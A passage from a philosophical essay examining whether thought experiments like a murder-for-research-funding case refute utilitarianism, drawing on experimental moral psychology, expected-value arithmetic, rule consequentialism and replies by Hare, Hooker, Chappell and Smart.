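The average rating was 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. The main difference between Push and Drop is that the killer touches the victim in Push. Yet about six in ten participants told Schwitzgebel and Cushman that it makes no difference whether one harms a person face to face or less personally, so many were probably reacting to something they thought irrelevant. Contact accounts for half the gap between Push and Switch, but the other half remains when the killer only pulls a lever, and Anna may not need to touch Ruth either. The experiment did not vary how much participants knew about the victim, and the case of the surgeon who draws lots suggests that such knowledge isn't what makes these killings seem wrong.

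Another possible source of error is *status-quo bias*, a preference for how things are just because they are that way. Our starting point does affect our choices. In another part of the experiment, participants learned that a disaster would kill several hundred people and chose between saving some for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among the philosophers, 79 per cent gambled when the options were described by how many would "die", but only 32 per cent did when equivalent options were described by how many would "be saved". The figures for the other participants were 83 and 43 per cent.

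We can test whether this kind of bias explains the verdict on Ruth by changing what happens by default. Suppose that Anna slipped Ruth a slow poison last night and now regrets it. If Anna does nothing, Ruth will die and the rich man will pay for the research. If she hands over the antidote, Ruth will live and he will keep his money. Ruth's death is now the default, so anyone who still thinks that Anna must save her can't be relying on a preference for leaving things alone. Thomson's case of the surgeon who poisoned the five herself supports a similar point.

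The critic may instead be applying *rules learned for normal life*. Klampfer (2018), in *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics*, argues that moral intuitions come from mental short cuts, which work well in common circumstances and lead to systematic errors in unusual ones. Someone who wants to know whether an act has a feature that is hard to detect unconsciously checks for an easier one and answers that question instead. Klampfer's example is a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who carefully removed from a case of incest the things that usually make incest wrong. People condemned it anyway. Killing usually costs far more welfare than it gains, and the stipulations in Sure reverse this, but a short cut from "killing" to "wrong" would ignore the change. (The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that even utilitarians should want such rules to be hard to break.)

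This explanation is plausible, but we can't call the result an error unless we know the right answer. We can show that an optical illusion has misled us by using a ruler. If the debunker uses total welfare to determine the right answer, he has assumed the theory he set out to defend. A critic will say that the stipulations removed the usual side effects of murder but left what makes it wrong, since Anna would still be killing someone who has done nothing to deserve it.

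### Ratios, risks and very large numbers

The defender may also say that we can't feel the difference between 10,000 lives and ten million. If so, our reaction hardly changes as the benefits of killing Ruth grow past a certain size. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes experiments on how people respond to the numbers. In one, Harry can save some people from a terrorist attack, but only if his plan kills one or more bystanders. Participants rated their confidence that he should go ahead from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should). Most were confident that he should not when 99 would die to save 100, and most were confident that he should when one would die to save 100. They split about evenly when one would die to save two.

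This is awkward for a critic who expects everyone to share her verdict. In Sure the ratio is 1 to 10,000, far beyond the point where most participants sided with Harry. But Harry is stopping a terrorist attack while Anna is earning a donation, and the experiments included no case of killing for money. If the payment matters to people, the results for Harry may not apply to Anna.

In a second study, the ratio of people killed to people saved stayed at one to two while the numbers rose from 1 and 2 to 10 and 20, then to 100 and 200. The average answers were nearly identical, although the net gain rose from one life to 100. Nelkin and colleagues think this may be rational, even though it might look like insensitivity to numbers, because killing 100 people to save 200 seems equivalent to a hundred separate choices to kill one person to save two. They suggest that many people are threshold deontologists,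 who think that a person's rights can be overridden only when enough is at stake.

A better objection to our judgement about Remote is that it may be insensitive to numbers. Most of us can picture ten thousand people, the population of a small town, but nobody can picture $10^{16}$ people or how they differ from $10^{13}$. If a reader would feel the same about Remote with either number, she isn't responding to the size of the benefit, which is the only reason for the killing.

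People also respond to probability in ways that are hard to defend. Participants generally favoured sacrificing four people to save five for certain, but opposed doing so for a 1 per cent chance of saving 500, which has the same expected value. When the harm was uncertain instead, they were on average as willing to accept a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 people as the certain death of one. A critic can defend this asymmetry by holding that we have no general duty to spread chances of rescue widely, as Nelkin and colleagues suggest.

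Another result is harder to explain away. Participants were confident that Harry should raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0 to 25 per cent to save two people, and that he should not raise it from 75 to 100 per cent. When they had to choose between raising the risk from 0 to 95 per cent and raising it from 95 to 100 per cent, they had no significant preference. Nelkin and colleagues admit that current deontological theories have no particular way to explain this. Few people would say, on reflection, that the last five percentage points of risk matter as much as the first 95.

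Here the debunker doesn't need to assume utilitarianism, because the participants would probably disown what influenced them. They would probably also disown the influence of physical contact, or of a choice between the words "die" and "be saved". But the critic will cite the fact that Anna would be killing someone as her reason, so the debunker can't rely on her disowning it.

### Applying the argument to both sides

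If unstable or suspicious origins discredit a judgement, they do so whichever theory it supports. Utilitarians like the verdict on Switch, where most people accept a death to save more lives. But when Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order in which participants saw the cases, judgements about Switch changed the most.

| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
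| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The middle of the scale, 4, means "neither good nor bad". People who saw Switch first rated diverting the boxcar as mildly good, and people who had just read about the hiker or the trapdoor rated it as mildly bad. People rated Push well on the bad side in either position. The order effect therefore gives us more reason to doubt the judgement about Switch, which agrees with maximising total welfare, than the judgement about Push, which conflicts with it.

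The order effects were no smaller among philosophers than among other participants. They were also no smaller among the half of participants who were told to reflect, consider other versions of the case and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Of the philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first, against 56 per cent when it came second. For the remaining philosophers the figures were 42 and 52 per cent, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on a philosophy news site, says that later studies have confirmed the basic finding.

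Perhaps the utilitarian can do without cases and appeal directly to a principle, such as that we ought to make the world better. Klampfer gives verdicts on imaginary cases no weight, but stays neutral on whether intuitions about such general principles are credible. Irrelevant influences can affect which principles people accept, however. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers had read some cases affected which principles they accepted afterwards. The doctrine of double effect was accepted by 62 per cent after one order and 46 per cent after the other. This effect did not reappear in 2015, when the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, but in that experiment philosophers' views on whether it matters if a harm is personal did vary with whether they had read Push or Drop.

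The appeal of the utilitarian principle is suspect for another reason. Kahane, Everett and colleagues point out in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017) that promoting everyone's happiness can sound attractive in the abstract, and that many people reject utilitarianism once they see what it implies. Ordinary people who endorse utilitarian principles do not tend to reject conflicting principles. They may be agreeing only that we should do good where nothing forbids it, which critics of utilitarianism also accept.

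Some utilitarians claim that objections to killing one to save five come from gut feeling and that support for it comes from careful reasoning. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues produced influential early evidence for this. However, several later studies linked willingness to sacrifice the one with psychopathy and reduced concern about harming others, so someone who would kill Ruth might be reasoning well or might just mind killing less. Nelkin and colleagues also doubt that people switch from a fast system to a slow one when the number saved rises from two to five. They cite work by Rosas and colleagues, who found that people answered more slowly when the benefits and costs were close than when the benefits were very large or very small relative to the costs. This seems to be better explained by the difficulty of close choices than by a slow utilitarian system, though Nelkin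 and colleagues think some of the cases also varied in other ways.

Kahane and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to separate the strands. People rate their agreement with nine statements. Five measure *impartial beneficence*, or equal concern for everyone's good; one says that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure. The other four measure acceptance of *instrumental harm*, such as torturing an innocent person to get information that would stop a bomb from killing hundreds. In the general population, the two attitudes were independent. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, while subclinical psychopathy was associated with greater acceptance of instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, the two attitudes were closely associated.

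Researchers have since used the scale in other languages. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (2025) also treats the two halves as separable. In the Chinese data in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026), however, the halves probably went together to a considerable degree. Reliability, a measure of how closely the answers to a set of statements go together, was 0.79 for impartial beneficence, 0.86 for instrumental harm and 0.89 for all nine statements. If the two halves were unrelated, the overall figure should be about 0.72.

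If ordinary people do separate the two attitudes, a judgement about Ruth concerns only instrumental harm. Someone could reject the killing and still believe just as strongly that a stranger's welfare matters as much as her own. So the case gives her no reason to abandon impartiality, which Kahane and colleagues regard as the philosophical core of utilitarianism. It threatens the claim that the best act is required whatever the means.

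### Far-fetched cases

Many people dislike extreme cases because nothing like them ever happens. When Anscombe read her paper aloud, someone in the audience imagined a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She replied that it would be strange to have much hope of averting a war by giving in to men who made such a demand. Worse, people who invent these cases assume that only two courses are open. The government might pretend to comply and arrange for the man to escape. Anna might take the rich man's offer to a newspaper, or help Ruth to fake her death. Anscombe also suspected that people who have agreed to do something terrible in an imaginary emergency will be readier to accept similar acts when there is no emergency. Critics of utilitarianism who use extreme cases therefore can't cite her in support of their method.

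The philosopher James Wilson has compared thought experiments with ordinary experiments, which can fail in two ways. An experiment lacks *internal validity* if it doesn't establish what it seems to establish about the people who took part, and lacks *external validity* if the result doesn't hold elsewhere. A judgement about Sure might lack internal validity because readers don't believe the stipulations. Nelkin and colleagues report evidence that people who are told an outcome is certain often substitute a lower probability of their own. A judgement about Sure might lack external validity because someone who is offered money for murder in real life could be arrested or deceived, and would have better ways to raise the money.

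A lack of external validity matters less when attacking a universal principle than when advising real donors. For example, in the Ticking Bomb case, torturing a terrorist is the only way to find a bomb that will kill a million people. This case may refute the claim that torture is always wrong, but it doesn't show that governments should be allowed to torture suspects.

Klampfer would go further and stop treating intuitions about imaginary cases as evidence. He says they have brought us no closer to resolving any controversial issue in moral philosophy, and that people disagree about even the most famous cases. In an online BBC survey of 65,000 people, 77 per cent would have diverted the trolley. In a survey of professional philosophers, 68 per cent would have diverted it, 8 per cent would not, and the rest gave some other answer. Researchers testing a drug can report an average effect across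 patients who respond differently, but it isn't clear what we would be averaging here. When people do agree, several principles usually explain their agreement equally well.

This last problem affects critics of utilitarianism less than people who use cases to support a principle. If killing Ruth is wrong, the theory is false whichever principle explains why. Klampfer grants that the Ticking Bomb is less problematic than most thought experiments in one respect, because philosophers typically use it as a counterexample to a universal claim and so don't need to generalise from it. The same is true of the funding case. His doubts about whether intuitions are reliable still apply.

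The disagreement among respondents also matters less if the case is not a kind of poll. The philosopher Guy Crain objected that fanciful examples don't resemble real decisions. Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, reply that such examples test whether a reader's beliefs are consistent with her own judgement of a case. An extreme example can also make a point easier to see. In the Monty Hall puzzle, you choose one of three doors, a host who knows where the prize is opens another door that is empty, and you may switch to the remaining one. Many people think switching makes no difference. If there are 100 doors and the host opens 98 empty ones, it is obvious that you should switch, and you can then see that the same is true with three.

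The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because anyone who doubts the answer to the puzzle can play the game a few hundred times and count the prizes, while there is no similar way to check whether Anna may kill Ruth. But Stoner and Swartwood require more than a first reaction. The judgement must survive reflection and genuinely conflict with the belief it targets, and an example fails if it asks readers to imagine something they can't.

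A critic can partly check this by asking a reader what she expects to happen if Anna goes ahead. If the reader expects the rich man to cheat, or Anna to go on killing for money, she has judged a different case, and her verdict is no evidence about Sure. If she expects 10,000 people to recover and go home, and still thinks Anna must not do it, a defender must find some other fault with her judgement.

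## Whether the calculation really recommends the harm

The sum in Sure leaves out the police, the newspapers and the institute's other donors, because the case stipulates that nobody will find out. Many utilitarians reply that killing Ruth would not maximise expected welfare once Anna allows for what usually follows a murder and for the chance that she has made a mistake. If they are right, Premise 1 of the objection is false, and a utilitarian can agree with the critic that Anna must not kill Ruth.

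### What usually follows a murder

Suppose the police arrest Anna and the rich man's payment comes out at her trial. The institute will appear to have profited from a murder, and perhaps to have taken part in it. Donors may leave, and patients may refuse to join its trials. Anna may be right that this is unlikely, but Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, points out that people caught breaking basic moral rules usually face blame, lost trust and perhaps punishment. These harms are so great that even a small chance of discovery will often make the act's expected welfare lower than that of refraining.

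If the killing became public, it would also set a precedent. Other rich men would learn that a donation can buy a death, and people who reason as Anna does would learn that someone has gone through with it. If it stayed secret, it would set a precedent only for Anna, who would probably find the next offer easier to accept.

Her willingness to kill would make other people trust her less. Few of us would want a friend who would steal our laptop and give the proceeds to charity. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, tested this in an experiment with 953 people. Some read about a woman called Amy, who could identify a vaccine and save many lives, but only by giving lab assistants injections that would kill. Others read about pushing a large man in front of a trolley. Each participant learned what another person thought should be done, and then received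 up to 30 cents to share with that person. The experimenters doubled whatever the participant gave, and the other person decided how much to return.

Participants handed over 20.1 cents on average to people who rejected the killing and 17.2 cents to people who approved of it. Given the choice, 70 per cent would have preferred a partner who rejected it. Participants also rated such a person a better friend, at 5.6 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale. In a second pair of dilemmas, about whether to help a relative or a larger number of strangers, they handed over almost the same amount to partners who chose the relative and partners who chose the strangers. So the loss of trust seems to come from a partner's willingness to harm people, not from impartiality.

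Three cents is a small loss, but these partners had only expressed an opinion, and a real murder would presumably lead to a much larger loss. Utilitarians also have reason to care because someone who gives as the theory recommends may save many lives over a lifetime, and fewer people will give this way if they associate the theory with murder.

### The funding case with the costs put back

Suppose that Anna's plan works 1 time in 100. If it fails, Ruth still dies, the rich man doesn't pay, and the scandal leads to 200 other deaths. In Sure, the plan then saves 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 lives on average, but it kills Ruth and causes another 0.99 × 200 = 198 deaths on average. The net result is 100 − 1 − 198 = −99 lives, so the rule forbids the killing.

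The figure of 200 lives is modest. At 5,000 dollars a life, it is what the institute would lose if the scandal drove away a million dollars in other donations, which is a fiftieth of what the rich man offered. The 1 in 100 is harder to justify, so it is worth seeing how much depends on it. If the plan works with probability *s* and failure costs *D* lives, the expected net gain is

$$10{,}000s - 1 - D(1-s)$$

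which is positive when *s* is greater than $(1+D)/(10{,}000+D)$.

| Lives lost if the plan fails | Net gain if it works 1 time in 100 | Net gain if it works 1 time in 10 | Chance of success at which the killing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 999 | 0.01% |
| 200 | −99 | 819 | 2% |
| 1,000 | −891 | 99 | 9% |
| 10,000 | −9,801 | −8,001 | 50% |

So if the damage is 200 lives, Anna should refuse if she is less than about 2 per cent sure that the plan will work, which is a very low bar for a killing. If a failed transplant did the same damage, the surgeon in Transplant would have to be more than 98 per cent sure of success, because she can save only five people. The reply therefore works much better against Transplant than against Sure.

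Likely gives the same results as Sure, because the money again saves 10,000 expected lives. So does Remote, if lost donations are the only damage. But in Remote the killing might also affect the risk of catastrophe in other ways. For example, a government might ignore a warning from the institute because people now associate such warnings with a murder. If the killing has even a 1 in $10^{11}$ chance of destroying the same future, the expected loss is $10^{-11} \times 10^{16}$ = 100,000 lives, ten times what the money would save.

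The 1 in $10^{11}$ is a guess, like the 1 in a trillion on the other side. If the chance is 1 in $10^{13}$, the expected loss is only 1,000 lives and the killing has a net expected gain of about 9,000. A notorious murder might also bring the institute publicity and money. General experience suggests that murder does more harm than good, but not how much more. In Remote, this reply gives Anna good reason to distrust the calculation that favours killing, but it doesn't give her a reliable calculation against it.

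### Evidence that one has made a mistake

Someone who works out that his share of a café bill is 4,000 dollars should conclude that he has made a mistake, even if he can't find it. The size of the answer is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well he has handled his other evidence. Reaching the conclusion that one ought to murder a stranger is similar evidence of a mistake, because most people who have reached such a conclusion were wrong.

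We can use this to estimate how likely Anna's plan is to work. Suppose that only one in every 1,000 people who seem to have an opportunity like hers really has it. Anna checks the rich man's promises and the institute's research as carefully as she can. Her checks have a 99 per cent chance of satisfying her if the opportunity is real, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't, because she may miss something or the rich man may be a good liar. Even after the checks have satisfied her, the chance that the opportunity is real is only about 1 per cent. If false opportunities passed her checks only 1 per cent of the time, that chance would be about 9 per cent, and with damage of 200 lives the calculation would favour the killing.

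The rich man is also the person who most wants Ruth dead, so he has a strong reason to tell Anna whatever will persuade her. Anna's own judgement may not be much more reliable. Hooker notes that calculating expected value requires knowing all the available options, their possible outcomes, and the value and probability of each outcome. Bias towards ourselves may also lead us to underestimate the harm we do to others. Anna takes no fee, which removes one source of bias, but she may still be biased by liking to think of herself as someone who can make hard decisions.

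Suppose a hundred people have made the same checks as Anna, feel as sure as she does, and each commit a murder. One of them saves 10,000 lives, while the 99 failures cause another 19,800 deaths. Including the murders, the deaths outnumber the lives saved by 9,900. None of the hundred could have known beforehand whether she would be the one to succeed.

### Judging an act and choosing how to decide

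Utilitarians often distinguish between a *criterion of rightness*, which is an account of what makes acts right, and a *decision procedure*, which is a way of deciding what to do. Someone who accepts expected-welfare maximisation as a criterion can think it a terrible decision procedure, and so doubt that Anna should do these calculations at all. Hooker imagines two procedures, each used to make 1,000 choices. The first picks the best possible act 990 times and causes a disaster the other ten. The second always picks an act slightly worse than the best, but it may well do more good.

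According to Hooker, nearly all consequentialists agree that people do better by following ordinary rules against assault, theft, lying and breaking promises than by always calculating. Calculating takes time. Hooker's example is someone who walks to work for months while researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy. Calculating also makes people harder to trust. If we knew that others would rob us whenever they convinced themselves it was for the best, we would spend much of our time guarding our belongings.

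Hare's *two-level* theory is one way to use the distinction. He sets it out in a reply to the philosopher J. L. Mackie in Frey's collection *Utility and Rights* (1984). At the intuitive level, we follow simple general principles, including principles about people's rights, and feel bad if we break them. At the critical level, we imagine ourselves in the place of each person affected and give equal weight to equally strong preferences. We use critical thinking to choose which principles to teach, but only God, or an imaginary being Hare calls the archangel, could do it perfectly.

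In Hare's example, Tom is consumed by desire for Ann, who only slightly prefers to refuse him. If we weighed these two preferences alone, Tom's would outweigh Ann's. But giving everyone the right to refuse serves people's interests better, on the whole, than any principle that favours the stronger desire. An impartial critical thinker would therefore want people to respect that right even in cases like Ann's.

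On this view, a well-brought-up utilitarian will find it very hard to kill Ruth. Hare discusses a similar case in his lecture *Moral Conflicts*, in which a man rightly breaks a promise to his children. It may seem irrational for the man to feel guilty, but we may suspect that someone who felt no guilt would be a worse person than most of us.

Hare lets us go beyond the intuitive level. According to the wiki article *Two-level utilitarianism*, he thought critical thinking necessary when our principles conflict, or when something highly unusual about a case makes us doubt that they fit it. The funding case is unusual, so a critic can say that Hare's theory gives Anna a reason to do the sum. Hare could reply that she will do it badly, and that nearly everyone who is tempted to commit murder thinks his own case is special.

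*Rule consequentialism* also uses rules in its criterion of rightness. In its modern form, an act is right if it is permitted by the rules that would have the best expected consequences if everyone internalised them. These rules presumably forbid killing for money, so killing Ruth is wrong even if it would save 10,000 people. George Berkeley held a similar view in 1712, writing that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* entry).

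This answers the critic by changing the theory. A rule consequentialist denies that we ought always to choose the act with the highest expected total, so she agrees with the critic that total expected-welfare maximisation is false. Some philosophers also think her position is incoherent. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* discusses a judge in much the same position as Foot's. If the rules matter only because of the good they do, why should he follow them when breaking them would do more good? The rule consequentialist can answer that she accepts a principle about rules because it best explains our considered judgements, not because she set out to maximise the good.

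Hooker would add a rule that we should prevent disasters, even if that means breaking the other rules. It isn't obvious what this implies for Anna, since the deaths of 10,000 patients sound like a disaster. But if everyone accepted a rule that allowed killing for a large enough medical donation, anyone with a rich enemy would be in danger. The best version of the rule would probably let us break a promise in order to stop an epidemic, but not commit murder in exchange for research funding.

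### Experiments on human subjects

Researchers face a less dramatic version of Anna's choice whenever an experiment might harm a few people and help many others. The theologian Hans Jonas thought that researchers who cared only about social benefit would finish risky studies fastest by using people who are easy to manipulate or unable to leave. Many introductions to research ethics therefore present protecting research subjects as a rejection of utilitarianism. The bioethicist Nir Eyal argues that utilitarians have good reasons of their own to protect research subjects.

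Medicine relies on people being willing to see doctors, take vaccines, join trials and sign donor cards without worrying that someone will let them die for their organs. Abuse in research threatens that willingness, and the abuse can come to light years later, as it did in several cases in the 1960s and 1970s. Eyal's case for consent, which comes from Mill, is that people usually know their own good best and care about it most, and that deciding for oneself is part of a good life. Giving subjects a veto may therefore do the most good in the long run, even if some of them use it unwisely.

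Eyal thinks that in some ways utilitarianism protects research subjects better than Kantian ethics, which tells us never to treat people merely as means. Suppose a woman freely volunteers for an important study that will probably injure her badly. A utilitarian may turn her away because her injury would damage public trust, but a Kantian may find it hard to overrule her for that reason.

But utilitarians would also loosen some current rules. Suppose researchers can test a vaccine either by deliberately infecting 100 volunteers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, or by vaccinating 30,000 people and waiting to see who catches the disease, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of death for each. The first trial is twice as dangerous for each participant, but its expected number of deaths is 0.01, compared with 1.5 for the second. Eyal thinks utilitarians have reason to prefer trials like the first,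 and to count the patients who die while ethics committees deliberate. His argument doesn't support killing Ruth, but it makes research ethics depend on what protects people overall. A critic will notice that a perfectly secret abuse would not damage trust.

### Naive instrumentalism

*Naive instrumentalism* is the practice of breaking ordinary moral rules whenever one estimates that doing so will bring a better result. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues against it in *The train to crazy town* (2026). His cautionary example is the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who gambled with his customers' deposits and went to prison.

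Chappell argues that calculations favouring breaking rules for the greater good are usually wrong, often because the person doing them wants a particular answer. We can't tell from the inside whether we have made such a mistake. Once we allow for this, he concludes, the expected value of violence, or of stealing to give to charity, is almost always negative. There may be exceptions, but we shouldn't expect to be able to identify them in advance. He compares this view to the belief that democracy works better than dictatorship, which we can hold firmly without claiming that no dictator has ever made a good decision.

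When a case looks like an exception, Chappell suggests asking whether common sense would recognise it as one. Almost everyone agrees that you may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, but hardly anyone would agree that Anna may kill Ruth for a donation. Chappell uses this test because common sense may contain useful information that our calculations leave out, and because it affects how other people will react and so how much the act will damage our reputation.

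Chappell thinks common sense should not decide everything, and that we should take unusual causes seriously and spread our efforts among several moral outlooks. He considers an argument for more ways to help people much less dangerous than an argument for doing something atrocious. He also denies that calling AI an existential risk incites violence against the heads of AI companies, because people can think a great deal is at stake, as they often do in politics, without thinking that assassination would help.

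The test will sometimes give the wrong answer. Chappell himself says that unreflective respect for convention helped to sustain slavery. In a society that approved of slavery, someone who hid a runaway would have broken a rule, and many of her neighbours would not have accepted her case as an exception. She was right, but the test would have ruled out her action. This seems less worrying in Anna's case, because conventional morality has more often gone wrong by protecting too few people than by protecting too many, and Anna proposes to remove someone's protection.

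Critics of consequentialism often say that rejecting the theory avoids extremism. Chappell replies that most people who believe in side constraints also allow them to give way when enough is at stake, so they too need a reason to distrust someone who claims that point has been reached.

### Stipulating the doubts away

A critic can answer much of this simply by stipulating that Anna knows her plan will work. In Sure, her evidence is already excellent. Chappell discusses this move in *Counterexamples to Consequentialism* (2012). He says that an ordinary surgeon who takes a patient's organs is reckless, since she is almost certainly not justified in expecting to get away with it. But he thinks matters change if the voice of God assures her that nobody will ever find out and that the operation will save the most lives. After vividly imagining the lives of the five patients, he has no trouble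 endorsing the killing in that case.

So this reply fails when the agent really does know. The critic may not need anything as certain as the voice of God. If failure costs 200 lives, the killing in Sure breaks even when Anna is only 2 per cent sure of success. If the rich man has already lodged the money with a lawyer and the treatment has done well in trials, Anna might reasonably be 50 per cent sure. The calculation would then favour the killing unless failure cost about 10,000 lives. A defender would have to argue either that a scandal could do as much harm as the whole donation could do good, or that no evidence could make Anna even 2 per cent sure.

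Chappell also uses the point about recklessness to debunk the intuition. In *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014), he says that stipulating that an act is for the best won't undo our aversion to behaviour that would normally be irresponsible. This argument discredits only the verdicts of readers who don't believe the stipulations.

### Wrong for the wrong reason

Even where the calculation forbids the killing, critics may object to the grounds for this result. In the sum that came to −99, Anna's plan led to 199 deaths on average, Ruth's and 198 from the damage that followed. On this account, Ruth's own death makes up only about 0.5 per cent of the case against murdering her.

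Frey describes this worry in his introduction to *Utility and Rights*. If killing people is wrong only because of its effects on others, there is no objection to it when those effects are absent, and good effects become a reason to kill. A utilitarian can add that killing also removes the victim's own future happiness from the world. But Frey points out that if only the total matters, we could make up the loss by creating a new person who would be just as happy. If a little of the rich man's money allowed a couple to have a child they could not otherwise afford, and the child's life went as well as the rest of Ruth's would have gone, the total would be no lower for her death.

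Frey explains why some people turn from utilitarianism to theories of rights, but leaves open whether they are right to. A utilitarian can reply that Ruth's death counts for exactly as much as anyone else's, and that it seems small in the sum only because so many other people would die. Hare's theory also allows Anna to refuse because she is horrified at the thought of killing Ruth, without first considering the institute's donors. The sum explains why it is good for people to feel such horror.

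A commenter on Chappell's 2012 post raised a related problem. People would lose trust in a hospital that killed patients for their organs partly because they believe such killings are wrong. If utilitarianism is true and the killings would save lives, that belief is mistaken, so why shouldn't a utilitarian want people to give it up? Chappell replied that the aim is to make people well off, not to make them agree with consequentialism, and that most people aren't self-sacrificing enough to visit a hospital that might kill them. This reply seems right about hospitals but works less well for Ruth, since a medical institute can accept a donation without endangering its own patients.

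### The Moral Murderer

Rivera-López (2012), in *The moral murderer*, accepts that the usual cases fail. He thinks that Transplant and the case of the judge who frames an innocent man rest on unrealistic assumptions, and that the acts they describe would undermine institutions a rule consequentialist would want to keep. He therefore designs a case in which cause and effect work normally and the crime strengthens an institution.

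The case relies on research by some economists who have found that executions deter murder. One estimate is that each execution prevents 18 murders. Rivera-López also cites studies suggesting that the victim's race and sex affect who receives a death sentence. Tom is a poor man in Oklahoma. If he murders a white woman in an especially heinous way, he has a good chance of being executed, and his execution will deter other people from murder. So if he cares about saving lives, it seems he should kill her in order to be executed.

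Suppose that the chance of his execution is *e*. On average, 18*e* people survive who would otherwise have been murdered, while his victim dies and Tom himself dies with probability *e*. The expected net gain is

$$18e - 1 - e = 17e - 1$$

which is positive if *e* is more than about 6 per cent. If Tom has an even chance of execution, the murder saves 7.5 more lives than it costs.

The usual reply is much weaker here. Tom doesn't need to keep the killing secret, because the plan works only if the police catch him and the newspapers report it. The crime doesn't make people lose trust in the courts, since the courts do what the public expects of them. He probably does have to hide his motive, because a court that knew he wanted to die might not sentence him to death, but this is much easier than hiding a murder.

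Chappell first answers that the evidence for deterrence is highly inconclusive. Rivera-López's argument requires only that the deterrent effect could easily have been real and widely known, so that Tom could reasonably rely on it. For anyone in the real world, however, the doubt is decisive. Rivera-López's own references include a paper by John Donohue and Justin Wolfers subtitled "No Evidence for Deterrence". If Tom is only 10 per cent confident in the estimate and thinks that otherwise executions deter nobody, he expects an execution to prevent 1.8 murders. Even if he were certain to be executed, he and his victim would die to save an expected 1.8 people. He would need to be more than 11 per cent confident before the murder could be expected to save more lives than it took.

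Chappell then supposes that the research is right and everyone knows it. He concedes that the murder could be morally worthwhile in that case, but doubts that it could be Tom's best option, since anyone so committed could surely find a better way to help. At 5,000 dollars a life, the price in the funding case, Tom could save 18 people by giving away 90,000 dollars, or 2,500 dollars a year for 36 years. So consequentialism does not tell him to commit the murder.

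Rivera-López anticipates this and points out that most people don't give away 90,000 dollars either. Even if Tom falls short of his best, he does more good than they do, so a consequentialist should blame him less than the average person. Chappell replies that it is hard to know how much good an ordinary person does by raising children or doing a useful job, and that execution would end whatever good Tom might still do, unless he was already dying. Chappell also distinguishes between judging the act and judging the person. On this view, neglecting distant strangers is a failing but isn't malicious, while a man who would rather kill a woman than save as many lives by giving money away shows something close to malice. He may therefore be more blameworthy than people who do less good.

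This plausibly explains what is wrong with Tom's character, but the difficulty about his act remains. If Tom is old, ill and penniless, he has no donation to make and little future to lose, and Chappell jokes that the case may apply most strongly to consequentialists in their eighties. For such a man, murdering the woman may well have the highest expected total welfare, even if the case doesn't stipulate secrecy.

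Another commenter doubted that such a case could show anything, because readers don't really believe that the murder would save 18 lives. Chappell agreed that what matters is how plausible readers find the story, and that this significantly weakens the objection. A critic can still ask readers who do believe the story whether Tom may commit the murder.

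## Accepting the verdict

Some utilitarians answer that he may. They hold that a murder is right if it saves more lives than it takes and the murderer has no better option, and that the same goes for killing Ruth. In *The Rights Objection*, MacAskill and colleagues call this reply *biting the bullet*.

People who accept the verdict don't have to like it. McCloskey had remarked that, as far as he knew, Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian who was happy to let the sheriff frame an innocent man. Smart objected to the word "happy" in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, writing, "I am not happy about this consequence of utilitarianism." He hoped the case would remain only a logical possibility. But he also thought it unpalatable to spare one man and leave hundreds to die painfully, and he accepted that a consistent utilitarian must take up McCloskey's challenge.

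Smart also had a reason for trusting the utilitarian principle over our horror at its implications. In science, observations are usually more reliable than the theories they test. He saw no reason why feelings about particular cases should likewise be more reliable than feelings about general principles, since the former may come from our upbringing. He admitted that upbringing might also explain the appeal of the utilitarian principle, and that in some moods he preferred to test principles against particular cases. He suspected that our moral feelings come from so many sources that perhaps no theory could satisfy all of them. If so, a horrifying implication is a weaker objection to a theory than it looks, because rival theories will have horrifying implications too.

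Later defenders are less apologetic. *What a way to go*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that in a suitably contrived version of Transplant the right thing is to kill a passer-by to save five. It denies that this is counterintuitive, since the verdict is "arguably quite plain to common sense". In *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog tells deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, to give up their view.

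The cases horrify most people, so this confidence rests largely on two general arguments. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to show that we must add up welfare, and several philosophers have asked what people would choose if they did not know who they were.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The classical utilitarians hardly tried to justify adding. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, quotes Bentham's instruction to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects, and notes that he never explains why we should sum them. Harsanyi's theorem, published in 1955, was meant to fill the gap. It has three premises:

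1. For each person, the ranking of prospects as better or worse *for her* obeys expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.
2. The ranking of prospects as better or worse *overall* obeys it too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Philosophers call the third premise *ex-ante Pareto*, because it concerns people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. The premises imply that, for a fixed group of people, we can choose a utility scale for each person so that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when its expected sum of utilities is higher.

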